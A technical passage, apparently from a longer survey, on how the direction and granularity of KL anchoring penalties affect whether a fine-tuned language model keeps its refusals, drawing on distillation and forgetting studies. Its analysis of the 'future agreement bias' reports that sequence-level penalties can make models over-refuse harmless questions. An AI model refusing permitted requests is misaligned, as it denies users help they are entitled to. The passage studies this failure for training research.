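The shapes of these two curves matter when other training keeps lowering the refusal's logit. Training on ordinary medical questions can do this through the shared parameters, and the pressure need not weaken as refusals become rarer. As a simplification, suppose the pressure is constant at 0.5, with λ = 1 and a student that starts as a copy of the reference. Forward KL then holds the refusal rate at 40%, and reverse KL holds it at about 55%. But if the refusal rate has already fallen below about 15% when the trainer adds the penalty, reverse KL pushes back with less than 0.5 and the rate keeps falling. Forward KL would bring it back up to 40%.

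Under a constant pressure of 0.7, reverse KL fails from any starting point because its push toward refusal never exceeds 0.64 for this reference. Forward KL still holds the refusal rate at 20%. So reverse KL is better at holding a firm refusal under moderate pressure than at restoring one, and it fails more completely than forward KL. In the earlier reward example, reverse KL also preserved firm refusals up to a point, but there the reward's pressure faded too as the refusals vanished.

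### Vanishing gradients and recovery times

Strauss and colleagues prove a general version of this difference. For forward KL, the absolute values of the logit gradients at a prefix sum to twice the *total variation distance* between the two next-token distributions. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and ranges from zero for identical distributions to one for distributions with no overlap. The forward KL gradient can therefore vanish only as the student approaches the reference.

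For reverse KL, the same sum is the mean absolute deviation of log(reference/student), weighted by the student's probabilities. It therefore depends on how much the ratio varies among the tokens that the student is likely to write. If the ratio hardly varies among them, the gradient is close to zero. The paper proves that the gradient can be arbitrarily close to zero while the total variation distance between the distributions is arbitrarily close to one, its maximum.

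A student that has stopped refusing can reach this position without settling on a single answer. Suppose it chooses among several opening tokens for an answer in the same proportions as the reference does on the rare occasions when the reference answers. The ratio between the two models' probabilities is then the same for all of these tokens. Only the tokens that open a refusal have a different ratio, and the student gives them almost no probability.

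A small gradient doesn't by itself prove that recovery is slow, because the reverse KL push grows as the refusal's probability grows. Strauss and colleagues say that earlier work had noticed the factor s but had not worked out how much it slows learning. Their Theorem 2 does this for a *tabular* student, in which every logit at every prefix is a separate parameter. The theorem concerns a token with initial probability s₀ under the student, and counts the gradient steps needed to bring it within a fixed distance of the teacher's probability. For small enough s₀:

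- Forward KL needs at most on the order of ln(1/s₀) steps.
- Reverse KL needs at least on the order of (1/s₀)^a / ln(1/s₀) steps, where a = 1/(1 + ln(V − 1)) and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

With only two tokens, a is 1 and the gap is large. In the example above, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 raises the refusal opener's probability from 0.0001 to 0.5 in about 6 steps under forward KL and about 490 under reverse KL.

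The theorem guarantees much less for a real vocabulary. With 150,000 tokens, a is about 0.08, so lowering s₀ by a factor of 10,000 only doubles the numerator of the reverse KL bound. The bound shows that reverse KL must eventually be much slower as s₀ approaches zero, but it guarantees little slowdown at a probability such as 0.0001. Because it is only a lower bound, the actual slowdown can be far greater, and experiments are needed to measure it.

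The gradient formulas hold for any model with a softmax output, but the recovery times hold only for tabular students, as Strauss and colleagues acknowledge. In a real network, raising the refusal rate on one dangerous prompt usually changes it on similar prompts. A student that has stopped refusing one phrasing but still refuses another could recover the lost refusals through training on the second phrasing, where reverse KL still has a useful gradient. Shared parameters could also slow recovery, if training on other prompts pushes those parameters the other way.

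Zucchet and Linderman note that Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts the step size of each parameter, is almost unaffected by the overall scale of the loss. If the anchor were the only term and all its gradients were small, Adam would largely compensate. But in an anchored loss, Adam rescales the sum of the task and anchor gradients, so a weak anchor gradient stays weak relative to the task gradient.

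### Two ways of combining the directions

A simple compromise is to add the two penalties, for example half the forward KL plus half the reverse KL. Gradients add, so the push on the lost refusal is at least half the forward KL push, or 0.45 in the example. By Theorem 2, the recovery time for this mixture is of the same order as for forward KL. In the two-token example, recovery takes 10 steps.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence also compromises between the two directions. It averages the reference and student distributions, then sums half the KL from the reference to this average and half the KL from the student to it. Because the average includes half the reference's probability for each token, the reference's probability is never more than twice the average, however rarely the student refuses. The log-ratio of the reference to the average therefore never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, which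 removes the unlimited growth that kept the forward KL gradient large.

The Jensen–Shannon gradient also has the factor s, and its push in the example is about 0.0005, less than half of the reverse KL push. Recovery to even odds takes about 1,300 steps. Recovery is slow partly because the Jensen–Shannon divergence has a smaller scale, which a larger λ could correct, but no fixed λ removes the factor s. Theorem 2 therefore groups Jensen–Shannon with reverse KL. Two penalties that both fit the description "halfway between forward and reverse" can behave very differently on a lost refusal.

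### New function names and mathematics problems

Strauss and colleagues tested the prediction on knowledge the student could not have had. The student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, came out in September 2024. The researchers collected 96 functions and other interfaces (APIs) from 14 Python libraries, all first released between October 2024 and April 2025. They used language models to write five prompts for each API, 480 in total. Each prompt was a short program that stopped just before the API's name, with a comment describing what the program should do. The teacher was the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, which they had trained further on the APIs.

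They distilled the teacher into the student with forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon and an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL, using three random seeds. On training prompts where the student initially gave the first token of the correct API's name a probability of at most 0.001, forward KL and the mixture quickly reached the teacher's rate of naming the correct API. Reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon were much slower, even at raising the probability of the first token.

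All four penalties used the full vocabulary, so the student's failure to sample the right token cannot alone explain why some were slow. The experiment also resembles a lost refusal in that the decisive token comes directly after the prompt, at a prefix shared by every reply. But the selection of prompts favours forward KL by design, and the student was learning names it had never seen. A student that has drifted from an aligned reference might recover faster, because it could once refuse.

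In a second experiment, Strauss and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with Qwen3 teachers of 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Before distillation, the students solved 13.0% and 23.3% of the test problems, respectively. Reverse KL matched or outperformed forward KL with every teacher, and its advantage grew with the size of the teacher.

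Under reverse KL, the tokens whose probability rose most were mostly already likely under the student. Under forward KL, the corresponding tokens often started with a low probability, especially with the largest teacher. Strauss and colleagues suggest that forward KL pushed the small students to imitate reasoning they could not carry out reliably, while reverse KL steered them towards solutions they could manage.

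That explanation applies less well to anchoring, because the reference and the student are normally the same size, and the student could match the reference exactly at the start of training. The student's starting probability of refusing matters here too. If the student still refuses a fair share of the time, the reverse KL gradient is strong enough to be useful.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, give further reason to think that reverse KL works well over short distances. They ran on-policy distillation with reverse KL for 200 updates on seven student–teacher pairs, in programming and mathematics. The loss fell by an average of 96.2% with the two teachers that were copies of the student given further reinforcement learning, but by only 25.1% with the five that were larger models. In some of the runs with larger teachers, the learning signal,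 measured as the squared size of the gradient divided by twice the remaining loss, had already dropped about tenfold while more than 60% of the loss remained.

This looks like the vanishing gradient that Strauss and colleagues describe, but Zhao and colleagues do not claim to know why the gradient weakened. Their measure also includes sampling noise, and without matching forward KL runs, the weakening cannot be attributed to the direction of the KL. Their theorem is more directly relevant to anchoring. Under some regularity conditions and with very small steps, if the teacher's parameters are close enough to the student's, reverse KL keeps reducing the loss until only a small remainder is left. The proof does not depend on how the teacher was trained, so it could also apply to a frozen reference and a student that has drifted slightly from it. The two successful teachers differed from their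 students by 0.03% and 0.5% in relative parameter distance.

### Estimating the penalty from part of the vocabulary

The gradients so far apply when the trainer compares the two models on the entire vocabulary. Comparing more than 100,000 tokens at every prefix takes a lot of memory, so many implementations use only part of the vocabulary. Zucchet and Linderman describe the two usual shortcuts.

The trainer can compute the penalty over only the *top k* tokens, meaning the k most probable in either the student's distribution or the reference's. Zhao and colleagues use the student's top 16. If the student gives a refusal opener a probability of 0.0001, the opener may well fall outside the 16, and then the penalty on that prefix would be the same whether the reference gave the opener 0.9 or 0.000001. Picking the tokens from the reference's distribution avoids this, since an opener with a probability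 of 0.9 is always among them.

How the remaining tokens are treated also matters. Some implementations rescale both distributions so that the selected tokens sum to one. As Zucchet and Linderman point out, the logits of all other tokens then get exactly zero gradient. Other implementations put the remaining probability into a single extra category, the *tail bucket*. The student then learns how much probability belongs outside the top k, but not which tokens should have it. If the refusal opener has probability 0.0001 and the whole tail has 0.01, the opener receives only 1% of the push on the tail. Even under forward KL, this would reduce the push on the opener from about 0.9 to about 0.009.

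Zhao and colleagues repeated the distillation of a 1.7-billion-parameter mathematics student with the full vocabulary, and the results closely matched those from truncating to the top 16 tokens. But the student could already solve some of these problems, so the tokens it needed were probably among its top 16 most of the time. Truncation should do the most harm when a refusal has nearly vanished.

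Using a single *sampled token* takes less compute. For reverse KL, the student draws a token, and the trainer raises or lowers its log-probability according to log(reference/student). The correct gradient estimate multiplies the log-ratio by the gradient of the token's log-probability, and on average it equals the full reverse KL gradient. Differentiating the drawn token's log-ratio directly does not work, because that gradient averages to zero.

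Reverse KL's push is an average over samples, and individual runs can miss most of it. In the example with a refusal probability of 0.0001, the student draws the refusal opener about once in 10,000 attempts, and that single draw supplies about 80% of the expected push. The rest comes from the answers, whose log-probability the trainer lowers slightly each time. If training visits the prefix 1,000 times, the student has roughly a 10% chance of ever drawing the refusal, so many runs will never receive the one large update that carries most of an already weak push.

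Forward KL needs samples from the reference model instead. At the same prefix, the reference model produces the refusal opener in 90% of samples, and training on those samples is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the reference model's refusals.

### Entropy and the switching rule

The *entropy* of a next-token distribution measures how spread out its probability is. It is zero if one token is certain, and 0.69 nats if two tokens split the probability equally. Zucchet and Linderman show that the direction of the KL affects the student's entropy. Once training with forward KL has settled, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's plus the forward KL that remains between them. A student that cannot fully match its teacher therefore ends up less certain than the teacher.

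The proof multiplies all the student's logits by a common factor slightly above one, which a language model can do by rescaling its last layer. If training has converged, this small change cannot lower the loss, and that condition gives the identity. The same argument doesn't give such an identity for reverse KL. In simulations, reverse KL usually lowered the student's entropy below the teacher's, but raised it when the task was too hard for the student.

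The forward KL result suggests that some firm refusals may become slightly less firm in an anchored model. However, this result is only an average over the prefixes used in training. In the OLMo 2 models, after supervised fine-tuning, the identity held on the fine-tuning data but no longer on the earlier pretraining data. An anchored loss also has a task term, so the identity does not apply to the anchor alone, even on the anchor's own prompts.

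Zucchet and Linderman tested whether lower entropy comes from the direction of the KL or from the source of the replies by varying the two separately. They trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on mathematics problems with three teachers, using each direction on the student's replies and on the teacher's. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it in every case. Training on the student's own replies raised entropy slightly, but this effect was two to three times smaller than the effect of direction. They ran each combination only once, but the pattern was the same for all three teachers.

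They also tried intermediate penalties from the Jensen–Shannon family in self-distillation on school mathematics problems. After 500 steps, pure forward KL raised the student's entropy, while every other setting lowered it, including the one closest to forward KL. This is consistent with Strauss and colleagues' finding that Jensen–Shannon loses what is distinctive about forward KL.

In other self-distillation runs, reverse KL made the student's entropy collapse. The teacher was a slowly updated copy of the student, so each loss of variety in the student passed to the teacher and back. A frozen reference rules out this feedback loop. Entropy is also a poor measure of refusals, since a model that always gives the same refusal to a prompt and one that always gives the same answer both have zero entropy.

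Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that a student distilled with reverse KL had high entropy at 6.8% of its tokens, against 18.5% for its teacher. Their method keeps the reverse KL penalty, estimated from the sampled token, at every position. Where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8, it adds a forward KL penalty computed over the teacher's top 16 tokens. Across six mathematics benchmarks, this raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the size of the student.

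The rule would miss most lost refusals if it were applied unchanged to an anchor. A choice between one refusal opener and one answer opener has an entropy of at most 0.69 nats, so the forward KL term would never switch on, assuming the 0.8 threshold is in nats, as is usual. Several alternative openers could lift the entropy above 0.8, but a firm refusal with a standard opening stays far below it. With two openers, the entropy is 0.33 nats when the refusal opener has 90% probability and 0.06 nats when it has 99%.

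Lowering the threshold would include some of these prefixes, but the rule would still depend only on the teacher's uncertainty. Reverse KL fails to pull the student back where the reference is confident and the student has moved away. A switching rule for refusals would have to compare the two models to cover those prefixes, for instance by adding forward KL wherever the reference gives a token substantial probability and the student gives it very little.

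## Penalties on tokens and penalties on whole replies

So far the push on a refusal has depended on the next-token distribution at a single prefix. But a reply passes through hundreds of prefixes, and its first few tokens determine which of the later ones the model reaches. Disagreement late in a reply changes the push on its opening if the trainer penalizes whole replies, but not if the trainer penalizes each token separately, even when the two penalties have the same value.

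### The chain rule for replies

A model's probability for a whole reply is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the prefix before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so for a reply y with tokens y₁, y₂, and so on,

log( student(y) / reference(y) ) = Σₜ log( student(yₜ | prefix) / reference(yₜ | prefix) )

Sequence-level reverse KL is the average of the left-hand side over replies that the student writes. The right-hand side can be averaged one position at a time. At any prefix the student draws the next token from its own distribution, so the average log-ratio there is the reverse KL between the two next-token distributions. Therefore

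KL(student‖reference) over replies = average over the student's replies of Σₜ (reverse KL at prefix t)

For forward KL, the ratio is inverted and the reference draws the tokens:

KL(reference‖student) over replies = average over the reference's replies of Σₜ (forward KL at prefix t)

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, a harmless question that the reference answers 80% of the time and refuses 20% of the time. The student has drifted, but it still opens with an answer or a refusal at the same rates, so the first token adds nothing to the penalty. The reverse KL over the rest of the reply is 5 nats after an answer opener and 0.5 nats after a refusal opener, so the rest adds 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 4.1 nats.

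### One loss value, two gradients

Training can reduce these 4.1 nats by making the student's text after each opener more like the reference's. It can also make the refusal opener more likely, because the two models differ less on the text that follows it.

The full gradient of the sequence-level penalty includes both effects. In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) write it as the sum of two terms. The local term holds the sampled prefixes fixed and measures how each next-token divergence changes. The future-credit term multiplies the change in each token's log-probability by the divergences at later prefixes.

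Most token-level methods keep only the local term by treating the student's reply as fixed text, which engineers call stopping the gradient. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) do this in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* to keep the computation manageable. They point out that the chain rule then holds only for the value of the loss, so the update is generally not the gradient of the sequence-level reverse KL.

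In the example, the token-level penalty doesn't push on the first token, because the two models already agree there. The sequence-level penalty pushes the refusal opener's logit up by 0.2 × (4.1 − 0.5) = 0.72 and the answer opener's logit down by the same amount. A training log would show 4.1 nats in both cases.

This difference arises only when the student generates the replies. The reference is frozen, so changing the student's parameters doesn't change the replies the reference generates. For forward KL on those replies, the token-level and sequence-level penalties therefore have the same gradient as well as the same value.

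For reverse KL in RLHF, the gradient depends on where the trainer puts the penalty. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gives the sequence-level update if the algorithm credits each token with all the reward that follows it. Adding the KL to the loss and treating the sampled replies as fixed gives the token-level update.

### Sequence-level distillation, MiniLLM and GKD

Sequence-level training began as a way to compress models. Kim and Rush proposed sequence-level knowledge distillation in 2016. As *From Teacher to Student* (2025) describes it, the teacher generates one reply to each prompt by beam search, and the student's loss is the negative log-probability it assigns to that reply. Beam search extends several of the most probable partial replies in parallel and usually ends close to the teacher's most probable reply.

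If the teacher sampled its replies instead, this loss would equal the sequence-level forward KL plus a constant. With beam search, the student trains on only one reply per prompt, and that reply may be of a kind the teacher gives less often. Suppose a teacher refuses 30% of the time, in one of three equally likely wordings, and spreads the other 70% over thousands of different answers. Each refusal wording then has a 10% probability, more than any single answer. A perfect search would return a refusal, and the student would learn to refuse every time.

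In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) replaced this loss with the reverse KL over whole replies. They argued that a small student cannot reproduce everything a large teacher might write, and that forward KL makes the student put probability on text the teacher would almost never produce. Because the reverse KL averages over the student's own replies, they minimised it with *policy gradient*, a reinforcement learning method. The student writes a reply, and training raises or lowers each token's log-probability according to a score. In MiniLLM, the score is the sum of log(teacher/student) over that token and all later ones.

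These scores are noisy because the score for the first token of a 500-token reply sums 500 log-ratios. If they vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, their sum has a standard deviation of about 6.7, so chance differences in wording could hide a 4.5-nat difference at the opening. Gu and colleagues therefore separated the current token's log-ratio from the later ones and computed its contribution exactly by summing over the vocabulary, so that only the later part still depended on sampling.

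Short replies also got higher scores, and students learned to write empty ones. By the chain rule, a reply's score is the sum of log(teacher/student) over its tokens. On the student's own text, each term averages to minus the KL, which is negative wherever the models differ, so each additional token tends to lower the score. Gu and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the later part of the score by the number of tokens remaining.

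Some students, especially small ones, produced degenerate replies, such as repeated phrases, that had high probability under the teacher. To reduce this, Gu and colleagues drew each token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. They then weighted each token's gradient by the student's probability divided by the mixture's. The exact correction multiplies these ratios over all the tokens so far, but they kept only the current token's ratio to limit the noise.

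The mixture would also change an anchor's effect on a lost refusal. In the earlier example, the student gives the refusal opener a probability of 0.0001 and the reference gives it 0.9, so the mixture draws the opener 18% of the time. The weight on each draw is then about 0.0006, which leaves the average push on the opener as weak as before. But the push comes from many small updates instead of a rare large one, and the student is regularly trained on continuing a refusal.

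Gu and colleagues trained students with 120 million to 7 billion parameters on about 12,500 instructions with human-written answers. GPT-4 scored both the students' replies and the human answers. On held-out instructions from the same dataset, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA student trained with MiniLLM received 76.4% of the human answers' score, compared with 73.7% for token-level distillation on the human text and 73.6% for training on the teacher's replies. MiniLLM differed from token-level distillation in the direction of the KL, the unit (token or sequence) and the source of the text, so the gain is only weak evidence about the value of sequence-level training by itself.

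*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal et al., 2024) trains on the student's replies but does not pass the gradient through the sampling of those replies. Its method, generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), compares the student's and teacher's next-token distributions at each prefix of a reply. It does not account for how the student reached that prefix, so it needs neither a policy gradient nor MiniLLM's corrections to the scores. The trainer can choose any divergence and mix the student's replies with a fixed dataset in any proportion.

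Agarwal and colleagues found that the best divergence depended on the task. Strauss and colleagues list Agarwal et al.'s paper among the sources of what became the conventional advice for distillation, which is to use forward KL when diverse output matters and reverse KL to suppress a teacher's low-quality output, though reverse KL also reduces diversity somewhat. This advice does not cover anchoring.

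### The future agreement bias

Strauss and colleagues analyse what the future-credit term does to the choice of a token. As before, let r be the reference's probability for a token at some prefix and s the student's. Let F be the reverse KL between the two models' continuations after that token, and let K be the reverse KL over everything from this prefix onwards, including the token itself. Their Lemma 1 gives the push on the token's logit under sequence-level reverse KL:

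(probability that the student reaches the prefix) × s × [ln(r/s) − F + K]

K is the same for every candidate token. The term ln(r/s) favours tokens that are less probable under the student than under the reference. The term −F favours tokens after which the two models' predictions are similar, even if the reference hardly ever produces those tokens. Strauss and colleagues call this the *future agreement bias*. A token-level penalty has no F, and its K covers only the next token.

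Proposition 1 in the same paper shows that the sequence-level update at a prefix is the same as a token-level reverse KL update towards a *tilted* teacher. The tilted teacher is the original teacher with each token's probability multiplied by e^(−F) and the results rescaled to sum to one.

For the question about household cleaners, the calculation is:

- Answering: 0.8 × e^(−5) ≈ 0.0054
- Refusing: 0.2 × e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.1213

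The tilted teacher refuses with probability 0.1213 / (0.1213 + 0.0054), or about 96%, although the real teacher refuses 20% of the time. If the student also refused 96% of the time, the penalty would fall from 4.1 to about 2.1 nats without any improvement in its answers.

Only the difference between the two values of F matters. Here it is 4.5 nats, which multiplies the odds of refusing by 90. Even if the reference refused a harmless question 1% of the time, a difference of 4.6 nats would make the tilted teacher refuse it half the time. Spread over a 300-token answer, that difference is about 0.015 nats per token.

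Because refusals are shorter and more formulaic than answers, F will usually be larger after an answer opener. On dangerous prompts, the bias would therefore help an anchor by adding to the push towards refusing. On harmless prompts, it would cause over-refusal, which Strauss and colleagues observed when they distilled a model on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests.

The bias does little to restore a refusal that has almost vanished, because the push still contains the factor s. For the refusal opener with a probability of 0.0001, the token-level reverse KL push was about 0.0011. If the models also disagreed by 20 nats after an answer and not at all after a refusal, the sequence-level push would be about 0.0031, still far below the forward KL push of 0.9. Strauss and colleagues prove a lower bound on recovery time for sequence-level reverse KL, and it is of the same order as their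 token-level bound.

The tilt also changes during training, because F depends on the current student. As the student learns to continue answers as the reference would, F shrinks and the tilted teacher approaches the real one. The sequence-level penalty is still smallest when the student matches the reference exactly. This bias therefore differs from the continuation term that Di and colleagues found for several teachers, which comes from disagreement among the teachers and remains after training ends.

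But the correction can be slow, because the push on the later tokens of an answer is multiplied by the probability that the student starts an answer. If that probability has fallen from 80% to 4%, the push is a twentieth as strong, so a student that rarely answers gets little training on the answers that would remove the bias.

### The bias in an anchored model

Strauss and colleagues study distillation, where the student usually starts far from its teacher. An anchored student starts as a copy of the reference, so its continuations match the reference's after every token. F is then zero everywhere, and the tilted teacher is the reference itself. Proposition 1 therefore implies that an anchored student has no future agreement bias at the start of training, although no experiment in their paper tests this case.

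The bias appears as the student drifts, and it accumulates over long answers. When two next-token distributions are close, the KL between them is roughly half the variance of their log-ratio. A typical log-ratio of 0.1 gives only 0.005 nats per token, but this adds up to 1.5 nats over a 300-token answer. If the student's answers had drifted this much and its refusals had not drifted, a reference that refuses a harmless question 2% of the time would act like one that refuses it 8% of the time.

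The choice of anchor prompts could make this worse. If the trainer of a medical assistant also applies a sequence-level anchor to ordinary medical questions, the anchor penalises every answer for the intended differences, which pushes the assistant towards refusing those questions. The task loss pushes the other way, so the assistant may still answer, but the conflict brings no benefit. A token-level anchor on the same questions would also resist the new wording, but it would not favour refusals because of it.

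### A path through a binary tree

Theorem 1 in Strauss and colleagues' paper shows how much harm the bias can do in an extreme case. The student moves down a binary tree from the root, choosing A or B at each of L levels, and reaches the correct leaf only by choosing A every time. The teacher chooses A with probability 1 − δ, where δ is tiny, at the root and at every later step of a path that began with A. If the path began with B, the teacher chooses at random from then on. The student starts by choosing at random everywhere.

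The student already agrees perfectly with the teacher after an initial B, but disagrees at every remaining step after an initial A. The theorem sets δ to e^(−L), so each disagreement contributes about L/2 nats and the total grows with the square of the depth. The teacher's preference for A at the root amounts to only about L nats.

For a sufficiently deep tree, a single step of sequence-level training moves nearly all of the student's probability to B. The number of steps it then needs to find the correct path reliably grows exponentially with L². Token-level training never lowers the probability of the correct first choice, and the number of steps it needs grows only in proportion to L × ln L. This holds for forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon.

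Strauss and colleagues also trained a Transformer on a tree with 15 levels and δ = 0.0001. The disagreement after an initial A starts at about 55 nats, while the teacher's preference for A is worth only 9.2 nats, so the tilted teacher's probability for A at the root is initially about 10⁻²⁰. Under sequence-level training, the network first put nearly all its probability on B, and corrected this only after matching the teacher at the later levels.

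This reverse order of learning follows from Lemma 1. Even if the student already matches the teacher's distribution at the root, the push there is zero only when the student's continuations are as close to the teacher's after A as after B, so the early tokens can't settle until the later ones have. Token-level training in the same experiment matched the teacher from the root onwards.

The theorem is about a tabular student that starts with random choices and learns from a nearly deterministic teacher. A copy of an aligned reference starts with none of the disagreement that causes the failure, so the theorem does not predict an exponential slowdown for anchoring. It is more relevant when a trainer adds a sequence-level penalty late, after the student's long answers have moved well away from the reference's.

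### Cases where looking ahead helps

Strauss and colleagues then change the tree so that every path beginning with B is correct as well. Sequence-level training now succeeds after one step, because it moves the student to the branch the student can already handle. Token-level training takes longer because it keeps moving the student towards the teacher's preferred path. The sequence-level advantage is temporary, since the penalty is still smallest when the student matches the teacher exactly, and the teacher almost never chooses B.

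A similar result appeared in arithmetic. Qwen3 models received 6,000 problems, with prompts that let them either work out the answer or write a call to a calculator. The instructions were to prefer direct calculation unless it risked an error, and the 8-billion-parameter teacher called the calculator in only 7.2% of its outputs. After sequence-level training, the 1.7-billion-parameter student called it for nearly every problem and got nearly all of them right, more than the teacher did. Token-level training made the student use the calculator less, and its accuracy stayed much lower.

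The sequence-level penalty succeeded here as a distillation method, but the same result would have been a failure if the goal had been anchoring, because the student replaced the teacher's usual behaviour with one that the teacher produced about one time in 14. The outcome was good only because the formulaic reply happened to be the better one. If the formulaic reply is a refusal, the shift may be good or bad, depending on the prompt.

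Agrawal and colleagues give a different reason to look ahead. They construct a two-step problem with three possible actions. The student has two adjustable parameters and disagrees with the teacher on one branch. Token-level training holds the first choice fixed when it computes the gradient, so it receives no signal to avoid that branch, and the average reward stays at its starting value of 1/3. Training with the full gradient changes the first choice and raises the average reward to 2/5.

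Strauss and colleagues note that the student in this example cannot match its teacher. If it could, it would remove the disagreement on the branch and have no need to avoid the branch. An anchored student can match the reference when the anchor acts alone, but it can't always satisfy both the anchor and the new task. Suppose it still refuses a dangerous prompt as often as the reference does, but gives far more harmful detail when it answers, and the new task keeps it from unlearning that detail. A token-level anchor would not change the refusal rate, while a sequence-level anchor would make the student refuse more often, which is the better result here.

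Agrawal and colleagues also tested the future-credit term on real models. Their method trains the student on its own replies, using cross-entropy towards the teacher's next-token distributions. On materials science questions, the method did better throughout training with the future-credit term than without it. They ran this comparison on only one subject, and they scored the student on correct answers, not on how closely it kept to an earlier model.

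This cross-entropy loss would need a change before it could serve as an anchor. Cross-entropy equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the reference. With fixed prefixes, this entropy does not depend on the student and drops out of the gradient. With the future-credit term it stays, because the student's early tokens affect how high the reference's entropy is later in the reply. The loss would therefore push even a student identical to the reference towards openings with predictable continuations, which would usually include the openings of refusals. Replacing cross-entropy with the forward KL in the future-credit term would remove this push.

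### Averaging over the length of a reply

Many trainers divide the summed penalty by the number of tokens in the reply, as Piskorz and colleagues do. This stops long replies from dominating, but it dilutes the penalty when the first token decides whether the model refuses, as in the earlier example of a 200-token reply.

When the refusal rate falls from 99% to 1%, the 4.5-nat penalty adds only 0.009 nats to the average over a 500-token reply. If the models also differ by a harmless 0.02 nats at each of the other 499 tokens, the lost refusal makes up less than a third of the penalty on this reply. Averaging also divides the gradients by 500.

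Averaging over tokens dilutes the opening token's penalty more in longer replies, so the effect depends on which model generates the reply. A refusal from the reference might be 30 tokens long, in which case the same 4.5 nats add 0.15 to the average, about 17 times as much as in a 500-token answer. A student that has lost the refusal will mostly write long answers, so on-policy averaging weakens the penalty at the opening token most after the refusal is lost.

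MiniLLM and the method from Agrawal and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging only the future-credit term. The current token's own contribution keeps its full weight, so the opening decision to answer or refuse counts as much in a 500-token answer as in a 30-token refusal.

Averaging the later tokens also removes most of the future agreement bias. Suppose the answer to the question about household cleaners has another 500 tokens and the refusal another 25. The disagreement then averages 5/500 = 0.01 nats per token after an answer and 0.5/25 = 0.02 after a refusal. With these averages in place of F, the tilted teacher refuses about 20% of the time, as the real one does. In the 15-level tree, averaging raises the tilted teacher's initial probability for A from about 10⁻²⁰ to 0.995. Theorem 1 is about the plain sum, so it does not show that a length-normalised method such as MiniLLM would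 fail in the same way.

With averaging, however, the student can lower its penalty by writing more. If 10 nats of disagreement are spread over 100 tokens, the average is 0.1. Adding 100 tokens of repetition on which both models agree halves it to 0.05, although the rest of the reply is no closer to the reference. A summed sequence-level penalty instead rewards stopping early. A token-level penalty with stopped gradients creates neither incentive, because it treats the length of each sampled reply as fixed.

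## Experiments on forgetting in general

In experiments on *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities during further training, supervised fine-tuning usually causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a forward KL towards the new answers, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL. Training with reverse KL therefore seems to preserve old behaviour better, even though forward KL tends to cover everything its target does.

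Most of the contradiction arises because the divergences being compared have different targets. Supervised fine-tuning fits the new data, which may contain none of the old behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning with a KL penalty fits a reweighted copy of the old model. Forward KL pushes the model to cover its target, so it protects old behaviour only when the target includes that behaviour, as it does when the old model is the anchor.

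### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained some models with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning. For the three language tasks they used GRPO, which scores each reply relative to others for the same prompt. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The answers for supervised fine-tuning came from stronger models, such as DeepSeek R1 for mathematics.

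Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method reached, because the settings affect both. With reinforcement learning, scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With supervised fine-tuning, gains on the new task came with substantial losses elsewhere, especially in mathematics. Larger models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when fine-tuned on chemistry.

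*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) found a similar gap in four Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The supervised answers came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table shows the results for the two larger models in percentage points. A drop is the average fall in accuracy on the other tasks, so a negative drop is an improvement.

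| Model | New task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

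Extra learning does not explain why supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than GRPO. On Countdown, supervised fine-tuning taught both models much less than GRPO did, but still lowered their scores on other tasks by about 30 points or more.

### What each method is fitting

Chen and colleagues begin their explanation with the rule behind the refusal rates in the earlier reward example. Under a reverse KL penalty of weight β, the best possible student gives each reply a probability proportional to

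(old model's probability) × e^(reward/β)

Maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL to a target distribution based on the old model. Two replies with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the old model, so the target retains much of the old model's behaviour. The target of supervised fine-tuning has no such link to the old model.

Chen and colleagues illustrated the difference between forward and reverse KL with bell curves. One peak stood for the old behaviour and another for the new task, and the student began on the old peak. Forward KL trained the student on samples from the new peak, while reverse KL trained it on its own samples. They measured how much of each peak the student overlapped, from 0 to 1, and compared the two methods once the overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9.

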